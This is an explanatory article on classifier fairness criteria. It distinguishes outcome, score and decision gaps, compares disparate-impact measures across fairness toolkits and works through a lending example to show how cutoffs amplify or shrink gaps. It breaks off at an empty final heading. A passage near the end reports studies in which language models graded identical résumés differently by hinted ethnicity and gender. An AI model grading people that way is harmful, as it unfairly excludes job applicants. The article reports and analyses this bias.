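# Gaps in true outcomes and gaps in predictions: fairness criteria for classifiers that use a protected attribute

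## Outcome, score and decision: three places where a gap can appear

A classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into classes. Today, a computer usually learns the rule from past records. Banks use classifiers to pick out applicants who are likely to repay a loan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how many American states and localities use them to help officials decide on bail, sentencing and parole. Classifiers often give the good result to a larger share of one group than of another. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed dozens of numerical tests, called fairness criteria, for judging when such a difference is unfair.

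A difference between groups is hard to judge because it can arise at several points. A bank that lends to fewer applicants from one group may be reproducing a real difference in repayment, or its lending rule may have created most of the difference in lending. An observer can't tell which from the number of loans alone.

Suppose the bank has a file of past borrowers that shows whether each of them repaid. The recorded outcome Y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who did not. (The file may be a poor measure of the target quantity Y*, which is what the bank really cares about, but for now we assume that the file is sound.) The file also holds features X, such as income, years in the job and earlier debts. Each borrower also has a protected attribute A, a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. With two groups, A is 1 or 0. A group-aware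 classifier takes A as an input, and a group-blind classifier receives only the other features.

The bank's program uses this file to learn a score S that estimates the probability that Y = 1 for each new applicant. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, the score with the smallest squared error is the share of people with the same features for whom Y = 1. If 80 in 100 people with a certain income and work history repay, each of them gets a score of 0.8.

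The bank turns the score S into a decision D by picking a cutoff t. It lends to everyone with S ≥ t (D = 1) and turns down everyone else (D = 0). The best cutoff depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank. If lending to a defaulter costs as much as turning away a good payer, the best cutoff is one half. If lending to a defaulter costs more, the best cutoff is higher.

"Positive" means only that a variable equals 1. In the bank example, 1 is the good result, so a "false positive" is someone who got a loan and failed to repay it. Researchers who predict default or re-arrest usually code the bad event as 1, and a "false positive" is then someone wrongly marked as a risk.

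### The three gaps

The share of a group for whom Y = 1 is the group's base rate. With P for a probability, E for an average, and the vertical bar for "among those with", the gaps between group 1 and group 0 are:

- outcome gap = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)
- score gap = E[S | A = 1] − E[S | A = 0]
- decision gap = P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0)

The three gaps need not be equal under these definitions, so *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) treats them separately. Its opening example is a company that trains a program on past hiring by human recruiters. The outcome is whether the recruiters hired an applicant, the score is the program's estimate of the probability of being hired by them, and the decision is what the company does after applying a cutoff to the score. Small gaps in the outcome and score can become a large gap in the decision. Below, amplification means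 a decision gap larger than the outcome gap.

### One ratio, two columns of data

Many people compare groups by division instead of subtraction. They take the positive rate of the group that does worse and divide it by the rate of the other group, so that 1 means equality. Computer scientists often call this ratio "disparate impact", after a doctrine in American law that involves a good deal more than a ratio. The name leaves open which column of the data to use:

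- on the recorded outcome: P(Y = 1 | A = 0) / P(Y = 1 | A = 1)
- on the decision: P(D = 1 | A = 0) / P(D = 1 | A = 1)

A bank could compute the first ratio without a classifier, since it describes only the file. The second ratio describes the classifier's behaviour, and the bank could compute it even for applicants whose outcomes remain unknown.

The term "disparate impact" has been applied to both data sets and classifiers since at least *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014). The paper formally defines it for a data set, which has disparate impact if the ratio, taken on the class to be predicted (for instance "will hire"), is 0.8 or less. It later applies the ratio to a classifier's output. The proposed remedy edits the features until nobody can recover the protected attribute from them, but leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged. A classifier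 trained on the edited features can then reach a ratio close to 1, while the ratio in the recorded outcomes stays the same. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (2019) defines a condition on the decision process and a separate index for the data set, but calls both disparate impact.

The same ambiguity appears in software. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents an open-source toolkit from IBM with more than 70 fairness measures. Its dataset metrics take a single data set and compute the ratio of base rates. Its classification metrics take two data sets, one with the true labels and one with the predicted labels, and compute the ratio from the predicted labels. Both results are called disparate impact because the toolkit is designed to treat a set of predictions as a data set with the same features and a different label column.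 In the toolkit's documentation, the two formulas differ only in that the dataset formula has Y where the classification formula has Ŷ. When Bellamy and colleagues charted the data before and after various repairs, they left out the repair method invented by Feldman's group, which changes neither labels nor protected attributes and so cannot change the dataset ratio.

Another function in AIF360 returns the ratio of base rates when given only the true outcomes, but uses only the predictions when given both. A user who forgets to pass the predictions will therefore get a plausible ratio that describes the true outcomes instead of the predictions. The Fairlearn library avoids this by defining its ratio on predictions only. However, it divides the smallest group rate by the largest, so the result does not show which group had the lower rate.

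Amazon's cloud division, AWS, separated outcome gaps from decision gaps more sharply in its bias-detection service, SageMaker Clarify, which sorts measures by whether they need a trained model. *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists the measures that need only the raw data, including the "difference in proportions of labels" (DPL), which is the outcome gap. *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* lists those that use the model's output, including the "difference in positive proportions in predicted labels" (DPPL), which is the decision gap. The ratio called disparate impact appears only on this second list. AWS closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, and its *Clarify availability change* advises users to compute the measures themselves, since they are simple arithmetic on counts.

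An "outcome" can itself be someone's earlier decision, as in the hiring example. AWS's *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)* uses the example of whether past applicants got a loan, rather than whether they repaid it, so a gap in that outcome is a gap in earlier lending decisions.

AWS's *Difference in Positive Proportions in Predicted Labels (DPPL)* recommends comparing DPPL with DPL. If DPPL is larger, the imbalance grew in training, and if it is smaller, the model did not increase the imbalance. AWS's *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias* gives figures for this comparison from a program that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. AWS does not list the ratio for the recorded incomes, but it can be calculated by division.

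| | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as high earners (Y = 1) | 11.4% | 31.4% | 20.0 points | 0.363 |
| Predicted to be high earners (D = 1) | 4.5% | 13.7% | 9.2 points | 0.328 |

The classifier more than halves the gap measured as a difference, but slightly widens it measured as a ratio. This happens because the classifier rarely predicts a high income for anyone. Recorded high earners outnumber predicted ones by about 2.5 to 1 among women and 2.3 to 1 among men. Both rates fall a long way, which shrinks the difference, but the women's rate falls by a larger factor, which also lowers the ratio of women's rate to men's. AWS says that the difference and the ratio give similar insights except in corner cases. That is reasonable for a single measurement, but it fails on AWS's own example when the classifier is compared with the data. A claim that a model "reduced"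 or "amplified" a disparity is therefore ambiguous unless it states which measure was used.

Such comparisons are also limited in what they can establish. According to *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), bias amplification "measures only whether the model matches the (biased) training data". A perfect match is desirable only if the labels are ones the model should reproduce.

### Three criteria

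A fairness criterion turns a comparison between groups into a requirement. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0)

Demographic parity compares decisions across groups and ignores the recorded outcome. It holds when the decision gap is zero and the decision ratio is 1. The income program is far from parity, at 4.5% against 13.7%.

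Parity in the score can mean a score gap of zero, which requires only equal averages, or the stricter condition of independence, which requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. The averages are equal, but a cutoff of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second. Plecko and Bareinboim write that a score may satisfy independence and lose it once someone applies a cutoff. Strictly speaking, that is true of equal averages but not of independence because, as *Classification* points out, if the distributions are the same, any cutoff common to both groups accepts the same share of each.

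Equalized odds brings in the recorded outcome, and compares the decisions of people who have the same one:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The two sides are true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. In the bank's case, these are the share of good payers who get a loan and the share of defaulters who get one. The income program correctly identifies 38.9% of the high-earning women and 42.5% of the high-earning men. It wrongly labels as high earners about 0.1% of the women and 0.6% of the men who are not. The program does not satisfy equalized odds, but it comes much closer to doing so than to satisfying demographic parity.

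Calibration within groups leaves the decision out and checks the score against the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and for both groups

When a score is calibrated within groups, 70% of the applicants in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. A loan officer can therefore interpret a 0.7 the same way for either group. The 70% is an average over everyone in the group with that score, so a particular applicant's true chance of repaying may be different. Calibration also does not guarantee that applicants above a cutoff repay at the same rate in both groups, because their average score may be higher in one group than in the other.

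### The running example

The following sections use one invented example with numbers small enough to check by hand. The bank has equal numbers of applicants from group 1 and group 0, and it knows a single feature x about each applicant, such as whether they have held the same job for two years. The groups differ both in how common x is and in how often people with the same value of x repay.

| | Share with x | Y = 1 among those with x | Y = 1 among those without x |
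|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| Group 0 | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Each base rate is an average of the two repayment rates, weighted by how many people in the group have x and how many lack it:

- group 1: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54
- group 0: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22

So 54% of group 1 repay and 22% of group 0, and the outcome gap is 32 points.

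## The score gap: what changes when the classifier sees the protected attribute

Suppose the bank gives its program both the feature x and each applicant's group. The score with the smallest squared error is then the repayment rate among people in the same group with the same x, written S = E[Y | X, A]. In the running example, the score is 0.7 or 0.3 in group 1 and 0.4 or 0.1 in group 0.

Averaging these scores within each group repeats the calculation that gave the group's base rate, so the averages are 0.54 and 0.22. The score gap is therefore 32 points, the same as the outcome gap.

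The match does not depend on these numbers. It follows from a rule called iterated expectation, or the tower property: the average of a group equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by their size. Here the subgroups are people with the same features, and each one's average outcome is its score. So for either group a:

E[S | A = a] = E[ E[Y | X, A] | A = a ] = E[Y | A = a] = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

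Subtracting group 0's line from group 1's gives score gap = outcome gap.

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) uses the same rule to prove the stronger result that the best group-aware score is calibrated within groups, and stays calibrated if the bank merges or discards other features, as long as it keeps A. The bank could ignore x and give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.54 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.22. The score gap would still be 32 points, although the score would no longer separate good payers from bad ones within either group. Matching gaps therefore don't show that a classifier is good, since a score that was 10 points too high for everybody would also produce them.

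The equality shows that the best group-aware score reproduces the gap in the file exactly. The proof works for any column of zeros and ones, so it doesn't show that the gap is just. If the file recorded loan officers' past approvals instead of repayments, and the officers had turned away good applicants from group 0, the best group-aware score would reproduce the full effect of their prejudice. Even if the file held accurate repayment records, group 0 might have defaulted more often because lenders charged it higher interest.

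### Taking the attribute away

If the bank lets the program see only x and not the group, the group-blind scores are the overall repayment rates of people with x and people without x. The groups are the same size, so 60 of every 100 people with x belong to group 1 and 40 to group 0. Their repayment rate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. Among people without x, the proportions are reversed and the rate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18.

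| | Share of the group | Actual repayment rate | Blind score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, with x | 60% | 70% | 0.58 | 12 points too low |
| Group 1, without x | 40% | 30% | 0.18 | 12 points too low |
| Group 0, with x | 40% | 40% | 0.58 | 18 points too high |
| Group 0, without x | 60% | 10% | 0.18 | 8 points too high |

Group 1's average score is now 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 42%, and group 0's is 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.18 = 34%. The score gap has shrunk to 8 points, while the outcome gap is 32 points. The blind score is still right on average across all applicants, and 58% of applicants with a score of 0.58 repay. But it under-predicts repayment for everyone in group 1 and over-predicts it for everyone in group 0.

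The errors follow a simple pattern. Among people with the same features, let π be the share who belong to group 1, and let p₁ and p₀ be the two groups' repayment rates. The blind score is πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀, so:

- it is too low for group 1 by (1 − π)(p₁ − p₀)
- it is too high for group 0 by π(p₁ − p₀)

The group that is the minority among people with those features gets the larger error, because the blended rate is closer to the majority's rate. The errors vanish if p₁ = p₀, since knowing the group then gives the bank no information beyond the features, or if π is 0 or 1, since the features then determine the group.

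The second case is common in large data sets. *Classification* points out that many features with a slight correlation to the protected attribute can together predict it accurately, as a browsing history can predict gender. Training without the attribute then produces essentially the same classifier, because the other features substitute for it.

Blindness narrowed the gap in the example because group 1's members had x more often and also repaid more often at each value of x. The blind score reflects only the first advantage. If one group has x more often but repays less often at each value of x, blindness can widen the gap. For example, suppose group 1 is unchanged but group 0 now repays 5 points more often than group 1 at each value of x, at 75% with x and 35% without. Group 0's base rate is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 51%, and the outcome gap is only 3 points. The blind scores are 0.72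 with x and 0.33 without, so the average score is 56.4% for group 1 and 48.6% for group 0, a gap of 7.8 points.

If group 0 had a 10-point advantage at each value of x, its base rate would be 56%, against 54% for group 1. The blind score would still be 7.6 points higher on average for group 1.

People with the same recorded features can differ in risk, for example because the records are less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines the under-reporting of family history of cancer, which is worse for some racial groups than for others. "No family history" is weaker evidence of low risk for a patient whose record is more likely to be incomplete. The race-blind algorithm under-predicted risk for Black participants. They made up 66.1% of the half of participants it ranked as most at risk, compared with 74.4% when race was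 included. Some relevant features may also not be recorded at all. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* suggests that race can stand in for environmental and social causes of disease that are hard for a clinic to measure. Dropping race from that model substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for lung cancer screening.

### The same label for women and men

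In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) studied COMPAS, a commercial test that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were rated high risk, 47.5% of the women were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who took "high risk" to mean the same thing for both would overestimate the danger from women relative to men. The company that sells COMPAS offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

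Part of the 13.7-point difference could arise because "high" covers scores from 8 to 10, and the men may have been nearer the top of that range. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because Larson and colleagues found that women were 19.4% more likely to get a medium or high score than men of similar age, race, criminal record and later re-arrest.

Eric Loomis objected to the use of gender in a risk assessment at his sentencing, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the argument from accuracy. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) quotes the court as writing that if including gender promotes accuracy, "it serves the interests of institutions and defendants".

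### What ordinary training tends towards

The best score is an ideal, and a real program only approximates it. Liu and colleagues asked how close to calibration within groups a program comes when its designers simply minimise prediction error and impose no fairness requirement. They measured the miscalibration by the average distance between a person's score and the actual rate among people in the same group with the same score. For squared error, they proved that:

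miscalibration ≤ 4 × √(L − L*)

L is the score's average squared error, and L* is that of the best group-aware score. As L approaches L*, the score's miscalibration must also shrink.

In the running example, the blind score's extra squared error is 0.0156, the average of the squared errors in the table, weighted by the number of people in each row. The bound is then 4 × √0.0156, or about 0.50. The actual miscalibration is 0.12, so the bound holds but is very loose here.

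Liu and colleagues give three conditions under which ordinary training should produce a well-calibrated score:

- the type of model is flexible enough to come close to the best score
- there is enough training data
- the available features allow at least an approximate prediction of each person's group

The bank's blind score fails the third condition because the bank can correctly guess an applicant's group from x only 60% of the time, and more data would not help. Small groups are also less well protected. The bound for a single group grows as its share of the population falls, because large errors on a small group have little effect on the overall average.

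Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a census file of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000. A standard statistical model that used every feature was calibrated by both gender and race. When they removed the group attribute, calibration became only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in each tenth of the score range. This overlap rules out large errors but not small ones. Removing sex probably had so little effect because the file also records family relationship, with entries such as "husband" and "wife".

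More training data improved calibration in these experiments but did not bring the score closer to equalized odds. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness standard only where we would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair anyway. Training tends to produce calibration by default, so a company that reports a calibrated score may have done nothing to make it fair.

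### Predictions with and without race

In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that doctors use to decide how often a woman needs a mammogram. The model predicts advanced breast cancer, an outcome that is hard to dispute. They fitted it with and without race and ethnicity, using screening records from 931,186 American women. The table gives yearly cases of advanced breast cancer per 100,000 screens among women screened annually.

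| | Observed | Predicted with race | Predicted without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 83 | 83 | 51 |
| Hispanic women | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| White women | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Asian women | 30 | 30 | 39 |

With race in the model, the gap between Black and White women is 43 cases per 100,000 in both the predictions and the outcomes. Without race, the predicted gap falls to 7. The match in the second column is exact partly because a logistic regression with a term for each group reproduces each group's total in the data used to fit it. The last column, which is more informative, shows that the largest errors are for smaller groups. White women had about 70% of the annual screens, so the blended rate stays close to theirs.

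The blind model may also create a gap. In the table, Hispanic and White women had almost the same observed rate, but the blind model predicts 4 more cases for White women. That difference is well within the margin of error.

Dropping race barely affected the model's ability to rank women by risk. The chance that it scored a woman who developed advanced cancer above one who did not fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. The harm came from shifts in the scores themselves. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the model with race placed 75.3% in the intermediate or high risk categories, while the model without it placed only 47.5% there. Among Asian women who developed advanced cancer, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7% when race was dropped. Including race also has a drawback. It put 58.5% of all Black women in those two categories, compared with 24.1% without it. Most of these women will never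 have advanced breast cancer, and some will have unnecessary scans and biopsies. Kerlikowske and colleagues judge the tradeoff worthwhile and recommend keeping race in the model.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found similar errors in diabetes screening, using a national health survey of 18,000 patients. Their race-blind model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. They assume that screening does more good than harm when a patient's risk is above 1.5%. The model gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, so a doctor following it would not screen. Yet close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. A 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 gets a score of 1.9% and would be screened, though the real rate for such patients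 is 1.3%. Overall, using the race-blind model would harm both groups, denying screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit and giving it to about 9% of White patients who could not.

The same problem affects lending. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that adding race and gender to the risk model made its estimates match actual default rates in every group. This would have removed the price differences between equally creditworthy borrowers from different groups. The audit presents this only as an illustration, because American fair lending law prohibits lenders from using such a model.

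### The case for leaving it out

All of these examples favour including the attribute because the recorded outcome is worth predicting accurately. That is less clear in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026), which used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. The hospital had admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. Adding race to the model raised the average predicted probability of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The share of admitted Black patients whom the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2%.

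Including race had the same mathematical effect here as with breast cancer, moving the predictions towards the gap in the records. But an admission, unlike a tumour, is a decision by doctors and patients, and it may reflect prejudice, poor insurance or a patient's reluctance to stay. If some of the gap in admissions comes from unequal care, predictions that match the records more closely carry more of that inequality into future care. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be better used to check a model for unfairness than to make predictions. Their data cannot show how much of the gap reflects unequal care and how much reflects different medical needs, so the study supports caution more than a general rule.

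Avoiding stigma is another reason to leave out the protected attribute. The American Heart Association left race out of its PREVENT equations, which estimate the risk of heart disease, because doctors and patients might take its inclusion to mean that racial differences in risk are biological. It offered an optional index of deprivation by postal area instead. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* objects that an area's average can be wrong for a person who lives there. In that study, 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. Dropping race would have lowered the predicted risk of a typical Black patient by about 3 points, which suggests that the other predictors already accounted for most of the 15-point difference. Avoiding stigma may justify a loss of accuracy that small.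 The loss is much larger for the breast cancer model, which missed more than a third of Black women's risk without race.

*Classification* warns that sorting people into groups that are too coarse or inaccurate can do harm. The Boston hospital's records had 33 entries for race and ethnicity, which Licoppe and colleagues reduced to five by keeping the first word of each. Kerlikowske and colleagues could not separate Pacific Islander women from other groups, although these women have a higher risk of advanced breast cancer. A group-aware score is calibrated for the groups in its records, so a distinct group recorded as part of a larger one still gets a blended estimate, as it would from a blind model.

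### Using the attribute in training only

Some computer scientists have proposed methods that use the protected attribute during training, to push the classifier towards equal rates of positive decisions, but withhold it from the finished classifier. These methods are meant as a compromise between those who want equal results and those who want a blind rule. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that they serve neither group well.

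If the other features fully reveal a person's group, a powerful enough program can work out the group without being given it and apply any rule that a group-aware classifier could. If they reveal the group only in part, the program has to rely on whatever features distinguish the groups, even if those features have no bearing on the decision.

Lipton and colleagues illustrate the second problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past employers had hired purely on work experience, and the men averaged 11 years to the women's 5. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. An ordinary classifier trained on this history was 96% accurate but hired women at 26% of the rate for men. They then applied one of the compromise methods, which raised the women's rate to 105% of the men's, largely by favouring long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. Several short-haired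 women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, while some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

Lipton and colleagues concede that no employer would knowingly give a hiring program data on hair length, so they repeated the test with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so they simulated past bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The remaining features, such as country and field of interest, gave only a weak indication of gender. The compromise method still rejected 43 students whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted. Although the method was meant to help women, five of those students were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

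Lipton and colleagues favour using the attribute openly, by scoring everyone as accurately as possible and then setting a different cutoff for each group. They prove that no blind rule with the same acceptance rates can be more accurate. Once the employer fixes how many people to accept from each group, accepting those with the highest group-aware scores is the most accurate choice. A blind rule either picks the same people or replaces some of them with people less likely to succeed. Separate cutoffs also keep the order of merit within each group, so a short-haired woman never loses out to a less experienced woman with longer hair.

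The proof assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, which are harder to estimate from small or unrepresentative data. It also doesn't settle whether an employer may hold two groups to different cutoffs, which the law often restricts and some people regard as discrimination in itself. Whatever the answer, Lipton and colleagues also object to the compromise because changing the training to equalise decisions distorts the score, so it is no longer clear what the score estimates. They would rather leave the estimate alone and make any adjustment when someone uses it to make a decision.

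## The decision gap: how a cutoff enlarges or shrinks a difference

Once the bank has its scores, it still has to turn them into loans and refusals. This step can change the gap between the groups even if every score is correct. To separate its effect from the score's, write the decision gap as a sum:

decision gap = outcome gap + (score gap − outcome gap) + (decision gap − score gap)

The first bracket is the calibration term. It measures how much larger or smaller the difference in average scores is than the difference in the recorded outcome. The second bracket is the cutoff term. It measures how much the difference changes when the cutoff turns each score into a yes or a no. Either term can be negative.

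The identity holds for any scores, even random numbers, regardless of what causes the gaps. On the right-hand side, the outcome gap and the score gap each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

The best group-aware score has a score gap equal to the outcome gap, so its calibration term is zero. For this score, any difference between the outcome gap and the decision gap comes from the cutoff.

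### How 2 points become 100

The hiring company invented by Plecko and Bareinboim shows how large the cutoff term can be. Its recruiters had hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, and its program knows only each applicant's gender. The best score is therefore 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. With a cutoff of one half, the program hires all of the men and none of the women. In points, the identity reads:

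100 = 2 + 0 + 98

Plecko and Bareinboim follow this change person by person with a quantity they call the margin complement, which is the decision minus the score:

M = D − S

Each man has a score of 0.51 and a decision of 1, so his margin complement is 0.49. Each woman has a score of 0.49 and a decision of 0, so hers is −0.49. A group's average margin complement is its rate of positive decisions minus its average score, so the men's average minus the women's is the cutoff term, 0.49 − (−0.49) = 0.98.

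A cutoff can also erase a gap. If the recruiters had hired 95% of the men and 55% of the women, both scores would round up to yes and the program would hire everyone. The identity would then be 0 = 40 + 0 − 40. Plecko and Bareinboim call this "bias amelioration", the opposite of amplification.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that, at a cutoff of one half, the score gap and the decision gap can differ by almost 100 points, and that no fixed multiplier converts one into the other. This matters for programmers who try to train unfairness out of a classifier. Average scores are easier to adjust during training than yes/no decisions, but narrowing the score gap may leave the decision gap as wide as before.

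### The cutoff in the running example

Suppose the bank uses a cutoff of 0.5. With the group-aware scores, the only people above the cutoff are the members of group 1 with x, whose score is 0.7, so the bank lends to 60% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. With the group-blind scores, everyone with x gets a score of 0.58, so the bank lends to 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0.

| | Decision gap | Outcome gap | Calibration term | Cutoff term | Correct decisions |
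|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware | 60 | 32 | 0 | +28 | 74% |
| Group-blind | 20 | 32 | −24 | +12 | 70% |

Both rules treat group 1 identically and are right for 70% of its members. In group 0, the group-aware rule refuses everyone and is right 78% of the time. The blind rule lends to the members of group 0 who have x, most of whom default, and is right 70% of the time. But 22 in every 100 members of group 0 would repay, and the blind rule lends to 16 of them, while the group-aware rule lends to none.

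Like AWS, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) subtracts the outcome gap from the decision gap. The result is the sum of the calibration and cutoff terms. For the blind rule this sum is −12, so the measure would show that the classifier narrows the gap overall, but not that the score narrowed it by 24 points and the cutoff then widened it by 12.

### Where the cutoff falls

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* derives the best cutoff from the costs and benefits of each kind of decision. For the bank, suppose a repaid loan earns an amount g and a default loses an amount l. Lending to someone with score S is worthwhile on average when S × g is at least (1 − S) × l, which gives:

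t = l / (g + l)

If the bank loses half as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the cutoff falls from one half to one third. The group-aware rule then also lends to members of group 0 who have x, since they score 0.4. The decision gap drops from 60 points to 20, so it is now smaller than the 32-point outcome gap instead of larger. This reversal comes entirely from the change in the bank's profit margin, because applicants are as likely to repay as before.

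The table shows the group-aware rule at every possible cutoff.

| Cutoff | Share of all applicants accepted | Group 1 accepted | Group 0 accepted | Decision gap | Cutoff term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | −32 |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.7 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 60 | +28 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.4 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 | −12 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 70% | 100% | 40% | 60 | +28 |
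| 0.1 or lower | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | −32 |

The decision gap rises, falls, rises and falls again as the cutoff comes down. Its average over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 equals the score gap. Here the decision gap is 60 points over half of the range, 20 points over a tenth of it and zero over the rest, which averages to 32 points. The equality holds for any set of scores between 0 and 1, because the share of people above the cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs, equals their average score. Cutoffs therefore don't widen gaps on average, since widening at some cutoffs is balanced by narrowing at others.

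At a cutoff of one third, 70% of the borrowers accepted from group 1 repay, but only 40% of those accepted from group 0 do. Calibration does not prevent this difference. Benger and Ligett (2026) show in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* how to find the most accurate rule that gives both groups the same repayment rate among people accepted and the same rate among people refused. The rule may treat the groups differently and decide some cases at random. No such rule exists in the running example, because borrowers picked from group 1 for their high scores would repay at least 54% of the time, the group's average, and nobody in group 0 scores above 0.4.

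### A fixed number of places

Often the number of available places determines the cutoff. A bank with limited money, for example, lends to the highest-scoring applicants first and stops when the money runs out, so an applicant's result depends partly on who else applied. The second column of the table shows that the decision gap is 60 points when the bank has enough money for 30% of applicants, 20 points when it has enough for half, and 60 points again when it has enough for 70%.

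When places are scarce, tiny differences in score can decide who gets one. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had identical qualifications but different languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering, which hinted at one of four ethnicities and at a gender. They asked 18 language models to grade every résumé from 1 to 100, and counted how often each ethnic and gender group had a résumé with the top grade for the job. Since the qualifications were identical, all versions should have tied. When the models gave a grade without an explanation, the average group had a top-graded résumé for only about 30% of the jobs. The groups with the highest and lowest rates were about 6 percentage points apart.

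These grades are not probabilities, so the identity doesn't apply to them directly. But they show that a shortlist of only top scorers can exclude people over differences that should not count. Most of that exclusion was spread across the groups.

A more generous cutoff can have smaller effects. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, in which about 35% of applicants passed a cutoff of 80 out of 100. The model's biases raised Black women's chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Black men's by 1.4. *Directional Bias Amplification* found amplification close to zero at almost every cutoff for COMPAS, a real score.

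### How widely the scores spread

Groups with equal average scores can still be accepted at different rates, in some cases because the bank may know more about one group than the other. Suppose 40% of each group would repay. The bank has detailed records on the first group, and scores half of its members 0.7 and the other half 0.1. It knows so little about the second group that it scores everyone 0.4. All the scores are calibrated. At a cutoff of 0.5, the bank lends to half of the first group and none of the second. At a cutoff of 0.3, it lends to half of the first group and all of the second. The outcome gap and the calibration term are zero in both cases, so the cutoff term accounts for the whole 50-point gap.

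Emelianov, Gast and colleagues studied a related problem in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020). They modeled two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality. The employer's estimates of quality are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. If the employer picks the candidates with the highest estimates, the group with less noise gets too few places when fewer than half of all candidates are picked, and the noisier group gets too few when more than half are picked. Selection rates are equal only when the employer picks exactly half.

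The noisier group does well when few people are selected because luck gives more of its members very high scores. Its top candidates are therefore not as good as their scores suggest. Emelianov and colleagues prove that requiring equal selection rates would raise the average quality of the people selected.

When the scores are calibrated, the disadvantage falls on the opposite group. A calibrated score accounts for noise by moving uncertain estimates towards the group's average, so the scores of the group that the employer knows less about are bunched together. That group then loses places in a selective contest.

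Weak information can also push each group's decisions towards the outcome that is more common in that group. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) calculated how often the most accurate possible classifier predicts each class when the features follow bell curves. If three quarters of cases are positive and the two classes' averages are only half a standard deviation apart, it predicts a positive for nearly everyone. In real data on drug consumption, where the features were weak, the more common class made up 78% of cases and the classifier over-predicted it by 12 percentage points. In breast cancer data with better features, the more common class made up 63% of cases and the classifier over-predicted it by only 2 points.

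Leino and colleagues compared classes within a whole population, but a group-aware classifier also over-predicts the more common class within each group. If one group's base rate is above one half and the other's is below, their rates of positive predictions move apart, as in the hiring example. If both base rates are above one half, both groups' rates of positive predictions rise and the gap may close.

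### Is the cutoff responsible?

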